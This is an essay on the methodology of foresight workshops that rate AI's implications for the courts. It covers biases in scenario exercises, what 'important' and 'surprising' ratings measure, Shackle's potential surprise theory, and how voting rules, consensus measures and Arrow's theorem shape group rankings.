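Participants imagined private encounters, each for 12.5 seconds at a time. They rated plausibility, which people may not treat as the same as probability, and the changes were modest. But if the effect carries over to scenarios about society, a day spent on mass unemployment will raise its apparent likelihood more than a day spent on procurement rules will raise theirs.

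### When the outcomes add up to more than 100%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on political experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He compared "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, with "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more easily. Foxes were generally better forecasters, but the scenario exercises hurt their forecasts more than those of hedgehogs.

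In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes an exercise on whether Canada would break up, a live question around the time of Quebec's referendum on separation. When asked the simple question, the experts gave probabilities that added up to 100%, as they should. Tetlock then split the outcomes into many smaller scenarios, with different combinations of election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. The probabilities they gave these scenarios added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for the foxes.

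A judge might give a 30% chance that AI will draft most rulings by 2040. Asked separately about three routes to that outcome that can't occur together, the same judge might say 15% for a new law, 20% for judges quietly adopting AI without one, and 15% for emergency measures to clear a backlog. Each number looks modest, but they add up to 50%, more than the judge's original 30%. People find it hard to keep the other routes in mind while thinking about one.

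Organisers could scale participants' probabilities back to a total of 100%, but according to Collins, experts who had to correct their totals didn't return to their original answers. Collins also reports that the foxes ended up no more accurate than the hedgehogs. Econlib (2006), which also covers an exercise on Japan's economy, reports that the scenarios led experts to raise their probabilities for events that then didn't happen, and that foxes who specialised in the subject were the worst affected.

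The totals are stronger evidence than the accuracy results. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100%, so a total of 158% is wrong whatever happens. The accuracy results depend on what did happen. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made people take a break-up more seriously was bound to look harmful. If Quebec had left, the same exercise might have looked helpful.

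Most workshop votes lack this check, because participants rate each implication separately and the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. If every rating rose by the same amount, the ranking wouldn't change. But a group spends an hour on some implications and two minutes on others, so the ratings probably rise unevenly.

### Do scenarios reduce overconfidence?

Practitioners reasonably reply that people often start with probabilities that are far too low. Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, cite a study of Scottish textile producers who saw other Scottish firms as their main competitors when the most serious threat came from abroad. Managers who have never considered foreign competition are in effect giving it no chance of mattering. A vivid story about it may push their estimate too high, but the new estimate could still be closer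 to the truth than the old one. Tversky and Kahneman also thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to assess probabilities.

Wright and Goodwin accept that a detailed scenario can produce unjustified confidence, and that one built from participants' existing assumptions may entrench those assumptions. They suggest inviting people with contrary views and using several scenarios with different chains of causes. But several scenarios may not be enough. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that forecasters who saw a second scenario pointing the other way became more confident in their original prediction.

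Experiments that test this directly have had conflicting results. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier ones, all on students. In Paul Schoemaker's 1993 study, MBA students gave ranges for quantities such as profit margins and market share, and widened them after using scenarios. That suggests they became less confident, but there was no control group. Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group in 1996 and found that scenarios made psychology students more confident in their fifty-year forecasts of matters such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. In the third study, Meissner and Wulf found that scenarios made students less sensitive to how a problem was worded.

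Phadnis and colleagues then tested experts in three real workshops at American transport agencies. Before each workshop, the experts judged possible investments, such as ports and railways, over a 30-year horizon. They judged them again after working on one scenario, assigned largely at random, or after seeing the others' scenarios too. At an ocean port, average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after all the scenarios, although 69% of the individual judgments had changed. This study also had no control group, so some of the changes may have come from a day of talking to other experts.

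After the experts worked through one scenario, 63% of their changed judgments on investments the group found useful in that scenario had become more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgments. They were supposed to be advising on the next 30 years in general, but they seem to have carried over conclusions from the one future they had been given. This evidence is partly circular, because the same people's votes determined which investments counted as useful. In a ranking workshop, a participant assigned to the mass unemployment scenario could easily do the same when voting on AI's implications.

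The third workshop produced the best result for scenarios, because it moved participants toward keeping their options open, which is a sensible response to uncertainty. In it, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways of investing. After they considered several scenarios, the share of choices for the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%.

Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) argue for more experiments in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*. They count 23 approaches to creating scenarios, few of which anyone has tested. Sceptics say a laboratory removes the complexity that scenarios are meant to deal with. Derbyshire and colleagues answer that medical researchers test treatments one at a time even when patients will need a combination, and that case studies can supply what experiments miss.

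They also discuss Schoemaker's view that the conjunction fallacy explains his result. If a vivid story makes an extreme outcome seem more likely, people may widen their ranges to include it, so one bias partly cancels another. Derbyshire and colleagues didn't find the effect in their own experiment, and they count the transport workshops as a second failure to find it. I would give the workshops less weight, because they measured confidence in a yes-or-no recommendation, which is quite different from the width of a range.

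### Attaching probabilities to the stages

Some organisers have tried to combine stories with forecasts. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes a workshop where each participant wrote a five-stage scenario from the present to artificial superintelligence (ASI, or AI far more capable than humans). Participants then discussed and revised their scenarios in groups of three. For each scenario, they imagined that events had followed it up to a certain stage and estimated when ASI would then arrive. They answered similar questions about the chances of humanity losing power and of a good future.

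Conditional forecasts address one cause of the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that the first judgment raises the second. A conditional question explicitly asks for the first judgment, so people need not confuse it with the second.

But participants also need to estimate how likely the story is to reach that stage. Suppose someone gives the first three stages of a scenario a 20% chance, and thinks a bad outcome has a 70% chance if those stages happen and a 10% chance otherwise. The overall chance of the bad outcome is 22% (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1). Someone who has spent the afternoon working through the story may leave with the 70% in mind. The workshop's guiding questions covered estimates like the 70%, but not the 20%.

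Asking for every stage's probability would fill this gap and show people how quickly a story becomes unlikely, but it wouldn't correct the probabilities they give. If the right figure for each of five stages is 70%, the story has a 17% chance. Someone who exaggerates each figure to 90% will get 59%, more than three times as high. Organisers could reduce the risk of exaggeration by collecting estimates before anyone reads a scenario, and by including "something else happens" at every stage so that the alternatives have to add up to 100%.

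Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback survey thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Their answers are evidence that they liked the workshop, but not that it improved their forecasts. Two people who later ran a version for a student AI safety group dropped the questions about ASI and doom, and thought this improved the workshop. They added forecasts of seven AI benchmark results for 31 January 2025, though in hindsight they would have used about three. Such forecasts cover only the first part of a scenario, but participants could check them within a reasonable time.

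## What participants rate when they rate importance and surprise

In most workshops that end in a ranking, participants rate how important each implication is, and sometimes how surprising it is, but they don't estimate its probability. "Important" and "surprising" each have several everyday meanings, so if the ballot doesn't define them, each participant has to decide which meaning to use.

### Four meanings of "important"

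Suppose the ballot in the courts workshop includes "one faulty AI system corrupts thousands of rulings". A judge gives it 9 out of 10 because it would be a disaster if it happened. A civil servant agrees that it would be a disaster but gives it 2 because it probably won't happen. An AI researcher gives it 3 because it couldn't happen before the 2030s and other problems are more urgent. A lawyer who checks rulings all day gives it 8 because it directly affects her work. These four people might have the same beliefs about AI and the courts, but they are rating different things, so it's hard to say what their average of 5.5 measures.

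The difference between the judge and the civil servant matters most, because it can reverse the order of a ranking:

| Implication | Harm if it happens (out of 10) | Chance by 2040 | Harm × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One faulty AI system corrupts thousands of rulings | 9 | 5% | 0.45 |
| AI-drafted claims double the queue for a hearing | 4 | 60% | 2.4 |

The corrupted rulings rank first if "important" means harm, but if it means harm weighted by likelihood, the queue ranks first, with a score more than five times as high.

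Multiplying like this assumes that a 9 is 2.25 times as bad as a 4, which participants probably don't intend. Many would use 4 for a nuisance and 9 for a catastrophe. If the corrupted rulings would cost £10 billion and the longer queue £100 million, the expected costs are £500 million and £60 million, and the corrupted rulings rank first again. Organisers who want expected harm therefore need to ask for a probability and for the harm in units such as pounds or people affected.

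If participants mean different things by importance, those whose scores are most spread out have the most influence on the average. Suppose 4 of the 20 participants rate harm alone and give the corrupted rulings 9 and the queue 4. The other 16 rate harm weighted by likelihood and round their scores to 1 and 2. The corrupted rulings then rank first, with an average of 2.6 against 2.4, even though 16 of the 20 participants think the queue matters more.

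A clearer question would reduce this problem but probably not eliminate it. *Surprise* (2013), a chapter on the psychology of decisions, points out that standard theories treat the value of an outcome as independent of how likely people think it is, but several studies have found that the two are related. Someone asked to rate harm "if it happens" may still give a lower rating to an event that seems far-fetched.

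### Three meanings of "surprising"

A participant might call an implication surprising because it seems improbable, because she had never thought of it, or because it contradicts what most people in the field believe. A judge may never have thought of prisoners using AI to reopen thousands of old cases, but find it quite likely once she hears it. A lawyer may have expected for years that AI would make the courts slower, even though that contradicts the usual view.

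The standard measure of an event's improbability is its surprise, which information theorists define as −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the event's probability. An event with a 50% chance has 1 bit of surprise, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. A 1% chance gives 6.6 bits. In the table above, the corrupted rulings have 4.3 bits and the longer queue has 0.7.

People don't feel surprise in proportion to bits, though. *What Makes Something Surprising?*, by the philosophers Baras and Na'aman, discusses the Robinsons, a Tennessee couple who won a lottery at odds of 292 million to one, or 28 bits. The Robinsons' friends have reason to be surprised, but a stranger doesn't, since somebody was going to win. Baras and Na'aman conclude that a fact merits surprise only if it is unexpected and significant to the person. It can be significant because it affects something she values, matters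 morally, gives her reason to revise her beliefs, or forms a striking pattern. *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2018) focuses on beliefs, and argues that surprising observations undermine the model a person is using and suggest that something else caused them.

If Baras and Na'aman are right, a surprise rating partly reflects importance, so the two ratings will tend to rise together. They also point out that psychologists' questionnaires don't seem to make clear whether people should report how surprised they *would* be or how surprised they *should* be. A judge who hasn't followed AI might be very surprised by a convincing fake recording but accept that she shouldn't be, because specialists have warned about such recordings for years. She could honestly give it an 8 under the first reading or a 2 under the second.

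A participant's surprise rating also depends on when she gives it. She can't be freshly surprised by a fact she already knows. Explaining an outcome may also reduce surprise. In some experiments, people who had to explain an outcome found it less surprising than people who only answered comprehension questions. Psychologists dispute how much explanation matters. Gerten, in *Understanding Unpredictability*, reports two experiments suggesting that surprise comes from unexpectedness rather than from difficulty making sense of an event. But by the time participants vote on an implication they have spent the afternoon deriving, they already expect it and can explain it, so organisers should collect surprise ratings when people first read the items.

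### A high score may describe the group

The bits formula uses one person's probability, and people who know different things will assign different probabilities. Suppose the five AI researchers in the courts workshop think there is a 60% chance that prisoners will use AI to reopen thousands of cases, while the other 15 participants think there is a 5% chance. The average surprise is 3.4 bits. If the organisers had invited five more AI researchers in place of five of the lawyers, the average would have been 2.5 bits, even though nothing about prisons or AI would have changed.

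The high score could mean that the researchers are right and most of the group hadn't kept up with the technology, or that the researchers are too impressed by their own field and the others were right to be surprised. Readers can't tell which from the average, but a high one is a good reason for the organisers to find out. They could ask, "Had you come across this idea before today?" and "How likely is it by 2040?", and publish the answers by profession. An item that surprises every judge but no AI researcher would be a good subject for a briefing for judges.

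### Shackle's potential surprise

The economist G. L. S. Shackle based a theory of decisions on surprise, beginning with his 1949 book *Expectation in Economics*. He thought probability worked for events that repeat, such as dice throws or insurance claims, but not for what he called crucial decisions, which happen once and permanently change the circumstances in which people made them. For example, an oil company that closes half its refineries can't repeat the decision under the same conditions to see how often it turns out well.

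Shackle proposed measuring disbelief instead. The decision-maker asks how surprised she would be if an outcome happened while she still saw the world as she does today. *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) illustrates this with a scale from 0 for "perfectly possible" to 10 for "impossible". *Shackle's analysis of choice under uncertainty* (Earl, 2023) explains that the disbelief comes from imagining things that could prevent the outcome. A 0 therefore means she sees no obstacle to the outcome, which is much weaker than expecting it. For example, heads and tails both score 0 for a fair coin toss, although each carries 1 bit of information.

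Because several rival outcomes can all score 0, the scores don't have to add up to anything. Suppose a group has listed three answers to the question of who will draft most rulings in 2040, and then someone thinks of a fourth:

| Who drafts most rulings | Probability before | Probability after | Potential surprise before | Potential surprise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 50% | 45% | 0 | 0 |
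| AI, with judges checking | 30% | 27% | 0 | 0 |
| Clerks | 20% | 18% | 3 | 3 |
| Private companies (new idea) | – | 10% | – | 2 |

The probabilities have to total 100%, so the new outcome's 10 points have to come from the others. The potential surprise scores can stay as they were.

At least one outcome in a complete list must still score 0. If every named outcome would surprise the decision-maker, then "something else", which Shackle called the residual hypothesis, scores 0. Believing in an outcome means finding all its rivals surprising, so her surprise if the outcome *doesn't* happen equals the lowest score among those rivals. In the table, she wouldn't be at all surprised if judges stopped drafting most rulings, because she thinks AI could easily take over.

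Shackle also thought that people focus on one gain and one loss from a choice, rather than weighing up every outcome. These *focus outcomes* are striking but still believable. In the courts, thousands of corrupted rulings, with a potential surprise of perhaps 3, would hold people's attention better than a week's extra delay, which is believable but dull, or the abolition of all courts, which is striking but which nobody believes will happen. Derbyshire gives the example of an entrepreneur considering a $5,000 investment. The loss that most holds her attention is $10,000, with a potential surprise of about 3, and the gain that most holds it is $25,000, at about 4. She compares this pair with the pairs for other investments and chooses according to how she feels about risking losses for gains.

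### Should scenario planners adopt it?

Derbyshire argued in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* (2017) that Shackle had supplied the theory that scenario planning lacked. Shackle's theory and scenario planning both concentrate on extreme outcomes that people still find believable, and both suit one-off strategic decisions. Shackle himself wrote to Michael Jefferson, then Shell's chief economist, of an "essential unity" between his ideas and Shell's scenarios. Jefferson recalls that Shell avoided attaching probabilities to its scenarios because doing so made participants lose interest in futures that looked unlikely, including very damaging ones.

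Derbyshire's other main argument is about outcomes that nobody has thought of. A forecaster can reserve some probability for "something else", but has no obvious way to decide how much, and people tend to reserve too little. The judge in the earlier example similarly gave AI-drafted rulings a 30% probability overall, but a total of 50% across three separate routes. When a new possibility appears, the forecaster may have to lower the probabilities of the others, and Derbyshire worries that policymakers will then neglect a serious risk whose probability has fallen.

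This worry seems overstated. In the table above, the first three outcomes keep the same order and ratios after the fourth appears, and each of them is less likely if there is another way things could go. People do tend to underestimate "something else", but Shackle's scale avoids this bias only because its users don't estimate how likely "something else" is. Some decisions require an estimate of likelihood. The £20 million laboratory for authenticating recordings was worth building if the chance of a collapse in trust was above 4%, and the minister can't tell from a potential surprise of 3 whether it was.

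Nobody can check a 3 against events either, because the scale isn't tied to anything objective, such as the share of red balls in an urn. Derbyshire considers this a strength, because it leaves people free to imagine what they don't yet know. For a workshop it's mostly a drawback, because one participant's 3 may not mean the same as another's. The theory also describes a single person making a decision, so it gives no reason to think that the average of 20 people's scores means anything.

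A long, persuasive story can also score 0 on this scale even if it probably won't come true. Under Shackle's axioms, if one event is perfectly possible, and a second would be perfectly possible once the first had happened, the second also scores 0, and so on for any number of further events. The five-step story about overwhelmed courts had about a 33% chance of coming true, yet someone who saw no obstacle at any step would give its ending a 0.

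Derbyshire counts the conjunction fallacy as evidence for Shackle, because it suggests that people judge more by plausibility than by probability. People may well think this way, but it would be odd to recommend a method because it reproduces a known mistake. Callahan (2015), in *Logical, psychological, and normative theories of choice under uncertainty*, criticizes a book on Shackle by Peter Earl and Bruce Littleboy for a similar confusion. Whether a theory is mathematically sound, whether people should use it and whether they already reason that way are separate questions.

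One older objection is that to judge how surprising an outcome would be, people have to think of what could block it, then what could remove the block, and so on without end. Older critics also found Shackle nihilistic because he sometimes wrote as if imagination did not draw on the past, which would make anticipating the future hopeless. He later admitted in a letter that he had taken this to an extreme. Meanwhile, most economists adopted Leonard Savage's rival theory, in which people can give a personal probability to any event, even a unique one. Shackle barely engaged with it. Earl and Littleboy (2014), in *Critical Perspectives on Shackle's Theory*, see his work as a forerunner of later theories of uncertainty that also don't require degrees of belief to add up to one.

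By 2026 Derbyshire granted that a unique event can have a personal probability, but objected that such a number depends on what people know now. Potential surprise seems to depend on the same thing, since Shackle asks how surprised someone would be given how she sees the world today. Derbyshire also suggests that focusing on extremes might have led Britain to impose a strict quarantine sooner in 2020. Perhaps it would have, but a strict quarantine also had an alarming worst case for the economy, and Derbyshire acknowledges that Shackle never dealt directly with choices involving several kinds of loss.

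### What happens when people are asked for surprises

In one common version of scenario planning, participants choose two extreme but "plausible" outcomes for each uncertainty. The word "plausible" is meant to let them consider more extreme outcomes than "probable" would. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does, and tried "surprising" as an alternative.

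The researchers recruited 264 graduates online in September 2021. Each participant studied diagrams of the forces affecting COVID-19 deaths in England and British house prices, one diagram simple and the other complex. The researchers supplied the August 2021 figures of 2,989 deaths and a median house price of £264,244. They then asked each participant for high and low values for deaths in February 2022 and house prices in August 2022, requesting "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" values depending on the group. The table gives the average gap between the high and low answers.

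| Wording | House prices, simple diagram | House prices, complex diagram | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |

"Surprising" roughly doubled the range for house prices compared with "plausible", and that result is solid. The result for deaths is less reliable. The overall difference comes from the simple diagram, since with the complex diagram "surprising" gave a slightly narrower range than "plausible". With the simple diagram, the standard deviation was about 124,000, three times the average, which suggests that a few people gave very large numbers. The reported p-value for the difference in deaths is 0.030, but this appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06.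 The complexity of the diagram had no significant effect on either subject.

Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people read "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way. The ranges for deaths didn't differ significantly between the two words, though for house prices "plausible" gave a somewhat wider range (p = 0.039, again apparently one-sided). Participants also rated 11 statements about the word they had been given. The statements about probability and plausibility formed a single cluster in the "surprising" group's answers but were partly separate in the other two groups'. So a facilitator who wants people to stop thinking about likelihood probably won't achieve much by writing "plausible" in the instructions.

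It's less clear that asking for surprises improves judgment. People asked for a surprising number will naturally give one further from what they expect, without necessarily taking it more seriously. Derbyshire and colleagues argue that a wider range is more likely to contain what actually happens, but that is true even of a range too wide to be useful. They acknowledge that their participants weren't experts and worked alone. The task also differed from a workshop vote, because participants made up surprising values instead of judging how surprising someone else's idea was.

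### The four corners of the grid

An organiser with both ratings can plot each implication on a grid of importance against surprise. The conclusions a reader can draw about an implication depend on which corner of the grid it falls in.

- **Important and surprising**, such as "one faulty AI system corrupts thousands of rulings". The group thinks this would be serious and wasn't expecting it, which is a good reason to investigate. If participants meant that it's improbable, the next step is to look for a cheap precaution. If it was merely new to them, someone should ask specialists, and if it contradicts received opinion, someone should compare the evidence on both sides. This corner may also be crowded, because people find significant things more surprising.
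- **Important and unsurprising**, such as "judges can no longer trust audio and video evidence". The group takes this seriously and either expects it or has heard about it many times. A reader should check whether anyone is already preparing. Familiarity isn't evidence of likelihood, and the whole group may share a mistake.
- **Unimportant and surprising**, such as "defendants choose the voice that reads out the verdict". The idea was probably new to most of the group, which makes the low importance rating the least reliable on the grid. People may have had only a minute to think about what would follow, so it's worth asking them again later.
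- **Unimportant and unsurprising**, such as "courts use AI to book rooms". This group wouldn't spend time on it. That's a weak reason for others to ignore it, particularly if the facilitator merged several notes into something bland.

Combining the two ratings into one score for "important surprises" is reasonable when the aim is to find neglected issues, and horizon scans that score novelty and impact together do something similar. But the combined score can be badly misleading as a guide to expected harm. Multiplying importance by bits of surprise gives 39 for the corrupted rulings (9 × 4.3) and 3 for the longer queue (4 × 0.7). The corrupted rulings score 13 times higher, although the longer queue had five times the expected harm on the same importance ratings.

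## How individual votes become a group ranking

An *aggregation rule* is the arithmetic that turns individual votes or ratings into one group ranking. Two rules can put different items at the top even when no participant's opinion changes.

Suppose the lawyers and the people from charities leave the courts workshop early, and the remaining twelve participants rank three implications by importance:

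- A: one faulty AI system corrupts thousands of rulings
- B: AI-drafted claims double the queue for a hearing
- C: judges can no longer trust audio and video evidence

The five AI researchers rank them A, C, B. The four civil servants rank them B, C, A, and the three judges rank them C, B, A.

### Five ways to count the same opinions

If each person places one dot, A gets 5, B gets 4 and C gets 3. Voting theorists call this plurality rule. It counts only first choices, so A wins even though the other seven people all put it last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* warns that plurality can elect a candidate who would lose a two-way vote against every rival. Here, A would lose to B and to C by 7 votes to 5.

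If each person places two dots on different items, C gets 12, B gets 7 and A gets 5, which reverses the first order. C had the fewest first choices, but everyone ranked it first or second. Facilitators tend to pick the number of dots by rule of thumb. 18F's *Dot voting*, guidance from a former US government digital team, suggests three to five per person. But the number can change the winner. In a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example with five voters and four candidates, two candidates tie when each voter has one vote. With two votes each, a third candidate wins, even though nobody ranked that candidate first. With three votes each, the original two tie again.

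The ranking also depends on whether people may put several dots on one item. If the researchers put both of theirs on A while everyone else spread theirs out, A would lead with 10, against 7 each for B and C. People use this option when they have it. McKenzie, Gill and Phaal (2019), in *Prioritisation by ‘dot-voting’ in roadmapping workshops*, observed planning workshops of 9 to 29 people who had five to eight dots each and could place them as they liked. They secretly marked a few participants' dots in three of the workshops and found that 11% to 28% of the marked dots were doubled up on the same note.

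The Borda count gives points by rank, so it uses each voter's whole ranking. With three items, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. C gets 15 points (5 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 3 × 2), B gets 11 and A gets 10. Condorcet's method compares the items in pairs and counts how many contests each one wins. C comes first here too, beating A by 7 to 5 and B by 8 to 4. The two methods sometimes disagree, and theorists still argue about which is better when they do.

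Finally, the organisers could ask for ratings out of 10 and take the average:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 5 researchers | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Each of the 4 civil servants | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Each of the 3 judges | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Mean | 6.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 |

These ratings fit the rankings exactly, but A is now well ahead. The researchers put A 7 points above C, while no civil servant or judge rated any two items more than 2 points apart, so the researchers' strong opinion outweighs the others' mild ones. A Q-sort would prevent this by fitting everyone's scores into the same grid. The median, or middle rating, is much less sensitive to strong opinions. By that measure, B and C tie on 5 and A comes last on 4.

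| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dot | 5 | 4 | 3 | A, B, C |
| Two dots on different items | 5 | 7 | 12 | C, B, A |
| Borda points | 10 | 11 | 15 | C, B, A |
| Pairwise contests won | 0 | 1 | 2 | C, B, A |
| Mean rating | 6.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 | A, C, B |

C comes first under three of the five rules, and it is probably the right choice if the aim is to find a problem that everyone is willing to work on. But the researchers may know something about how AI systems fail that the judges and civil servants don't, in which case their 10s could be the most useful information on the ballots. The mean takes account of how strongly people feel, but it only works if a researcher's 10 means the same as a judge's 10. Borda points and pairwise contests don't need that assumption, because they ignore how strongly people feel.

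A breakdown by profession would often be more informative than any single ranking. *Dot sticking*, a guide from Cambridge University's Institute for Manufacturing, suggests giving each type of stakeholder a different colour of dot. In the courts workshop, the colours would show that all five of A's dots came from AI researchers.

### Splitting and merging items

Suppose the facilitator had left two near-identical notes on the wall in place of A: "a software error corrupts thousands of rulings" and "a hacked AI system corrupts thousands of rulings". Three researchers put their single dot on the first note and two put theirs on the second. This division of A's support, called vote splitting, puts B in the lead with 4 dots, although everyone has the same opinions as before.

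Merging items can have the opposite effect. If the facilitator combined B and C into "courts struggle to cope with AI", the new item would get 7 dots and rank above A, which has 5. When each participant has one dot, a broad item gets the votes of everyone who would have chosen any of the items it combines, so vague headings tend to rank above specific ones.

Extra dots don't solve the problem. In the two-dot vote, the researchers would now put one dot on each version of A. C would lose the five dots it got as their second choice, falling from 12 to 7 and tying with B.

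Under Borda points, splitting an item can even help it. Suppose the civil servants and judges all rank the software error third and the hacked system last. With four items, the points run from 3 down to 0, so C gets 22 points, the software error 20, B 18 and the hacked system 12. A was last before the split, but the software error version of it is now second because it gains a point from everyone who ranks the hacked system below it.

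Pairwise contests handle near-duplicates best. C still beats each version of A by 7 to 5, and its contest with B hasn't changed. But few workshop organizers would want to count every contest, because a list of 25 items has 300 pairs. A simpler precaution is to look for near-duplicates before the vote and ask the people who wrote them whether they mean the same thing. 18F advises placing similar notes next to each other but removing only exact duplicates, which keeps the original wording but leaves the risk of a split vote.

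### Measuring how far people agree

Every rule in the example except the median produces a winner, but a winner isn't evidence of agreement. *Kendall's W* measures how similar people's rankings are, from 0 for no overall agreement to 1 when everyone gives the same order. ProofWiki's *Kendall's Coefficient of Concordance* gives the formula:

*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *m* is the number of people and *n* is the number of items. Each item's total is the sum of the ranks it received, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. A has five first places and seven third places, so its total is 5 × 1 + 7 × 3 = 26. B's total is 25 and C's is 21. The average is 24 and the differences are 2, 1 and −3, so *S* = 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. With 12 people and 3 items, *W* = (12 × 14) / (144 × 3 × 8), which is about 0.05.

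That is almost no agreement. Twelve people who each ranked three items at random would average about 0.08. Even so, a report could truthfully say that the group ranked C first.

A low *W* can come from a divided group as well as from random answers. The twelve people here belong to two camps with fairly clear and nearly opposite views, and if the organisers left out the researchers, *W* for the remaining seven would be 0.76. So it's worth calculating *W* within professions as well as for the whole group.

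Statistical significance is a poor guide to how much people agree. With 46 people and 20 items, a *W* of 0.05 indicates weak agreement but is still significant at about the 0.001 level, which means only that the rankings probably aren't pure chance. Organisers also need everyone's ranking of every item to calculate *W* properly, and a dot vote doesn't provide that.

A common measure of disagreement in ratings is the *interquartile range*, which is the spread of the ratings that remain after dropping the lowest quarter and the highest quarter. It is 6 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, so people disagree most about A, the item with the highest mean.

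Many Delphi studies count an interquartile range of 1 or less on a five-point scale as consensus. *Q sample construction*, a study of opinions about codeine dependence that used this rule, traces it to earlier researchers who used the interquartile *deviation*, which is half the range, and didn't report using a five-point scale. The rule is stricter than its supposed source, so it may do little harm, but it's an untested threshold that people have copied.

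*Percentage agreement* is simpler and more popular. It is the share of people whose rating falls in a chosen part of the scale, such as "agree" or "strongly agree". Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies and found that 81% defined consensus this way. According to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, researchers usually require 70% to 80% agreement. But one earlier review, summarised in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, found cut-offs from 20% to 100%.

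Someone must also choose a second cut-off, the lowest rating that counts as agreeing that an item is important. If that cut-off is 4 out of 10, all twelve people agree that A is important, compared with 58% for B and for C. If it is 5, A drops to 42% while B and C stay at 58%, so A moves from first place to last.

Schifano and Niederberger describe a comparison of three-, five- and nine-point scales, all with a 75% cut-off. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, but the definition of consensus included a different number of points on each scale. The differences in consensus may therefore be due more to the definitions than to the scales.

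*Consensus among healthcare stakeholders on a collaborative medication therapy management model* sensibly recommends combining several measures, but even a combination can miss a strongly opposed minority. *Updating international consensus on best practice in care of the dying* reserves "very high agreement" for items with a median of 5 out of 5, at least 80% agreement and an interquartile range of 0. If 16 of 20 people rate an item 5 and the other four rate it 1, it passes all three tests, although a fifth of the group disagrees as strongly as the scale allows. A bar chart of the ratings would show this minority.

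### Arrow's theorem

Since all of these rules have awkward features, it's natural to hope that somebody will invent a better one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there are limits to how good a rule can be. When there are at least three items, no rule for combining rankings has all five of the following properties, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out more formally:

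- It works for any rankings that people might hand in.
- It always produces an order, perhaps with ties, and never goes round in a circle.
- If everyone ranks one item above another, the group ranking does too.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.
- The group's order of any two items depends only on how people rank those two. This is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

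Pairwise voting lacks the second property. Suppose four people rank three items A, B, C, four rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 8 to 4, so the votes produce no group order.

Borda points lack the fifth property. Suppose the four civil servants in the original example change their ranking from B, C, A to B, A, C. Everyone still ranks B and C in the same order as before, but C's lead of 15 to 11 over B becomes a tie at 11 each. The civil servants' new ranking of A has changed the group's comparison of B and C.

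The theorem shows that no rule can have all five properties for *every* possible set of ballots. This doesn't make group rankings meaningless, as people sometimes think. Many sets of ballots cause no problem, and pairwise voting gives a clear order of C, B, A for the twelve people above. Some rules are also less bad than others. For example, it's reasonable to give up the fifth property if people's opinion of A is relevant to how strongly they feel about B and C.

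The theorem also applies only to rankings. If an odd number of people instead grade each item, for instance from "trivial" to "catastrophic", ranking the items by median grade has all five properties, once they are restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his framework had left grades out. But the grades have to mean roughly the same thing to everyone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a similar impossibility result applies if people's standards might differ widely. This condition may be hard to meet in a workshop, where participants may be using four different meanings of "important".

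Voting cycles can also be avoided when the options lie along a line. If an odd number of people vote on whether new court rules should start in 2027, 2030 or 2035, and each likes a date less the further it is from their favourite, pairwise votes can't form a cycle. The economist Duncan Black proved this in 1948. Corrupted rulings, longer queues and fake recordings don't lie along any obvious line, so workshop rankings can't rely on his result.

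Organisers should choose the rule before seeing the ballots. Otherwise someone who knows the arithmetic can pick A or C and find a respectable rule that puts it first. The theorem is not about whether the participants are right about AI, and a unanimous group can still be wrong even though it has no aggregation problem.

### Tactical voting

So far the twelve people have voted honestly. But participants may care what the published report says, perhaps because they want funding for their own subject or dislike a rival's, and each rule gives them some way to influence the report by voting dishonestly.

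In the one-dot vote, the judges might guess that C has no chance and move their three dots to B, which they prefer to A. B would then win by 7 to 5. With ratings, people can exaggerate. If the civil servants and judges give A a 0 instead of the 4 they think it deserves, its mean falls from 6.5 to 4.2, and C comes first with 4.4. These lower ratings wouldn't change the ranking by median, since A's median was already below the others', but people can manipulate medians in other cases.

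Tactical voting can also backfire. Suppose the civil servants' true ranking is B, C, A, but they try to help B in the Borda count by submitting B, A, C, which was their honest ranking in the last section. A then comes first with 14 points, against 11 each for B and C, even though the civil servants consider A the least important item. When critics pointed out that people could manipulate his method, Borda is said to have replied that he meant it for honest people.

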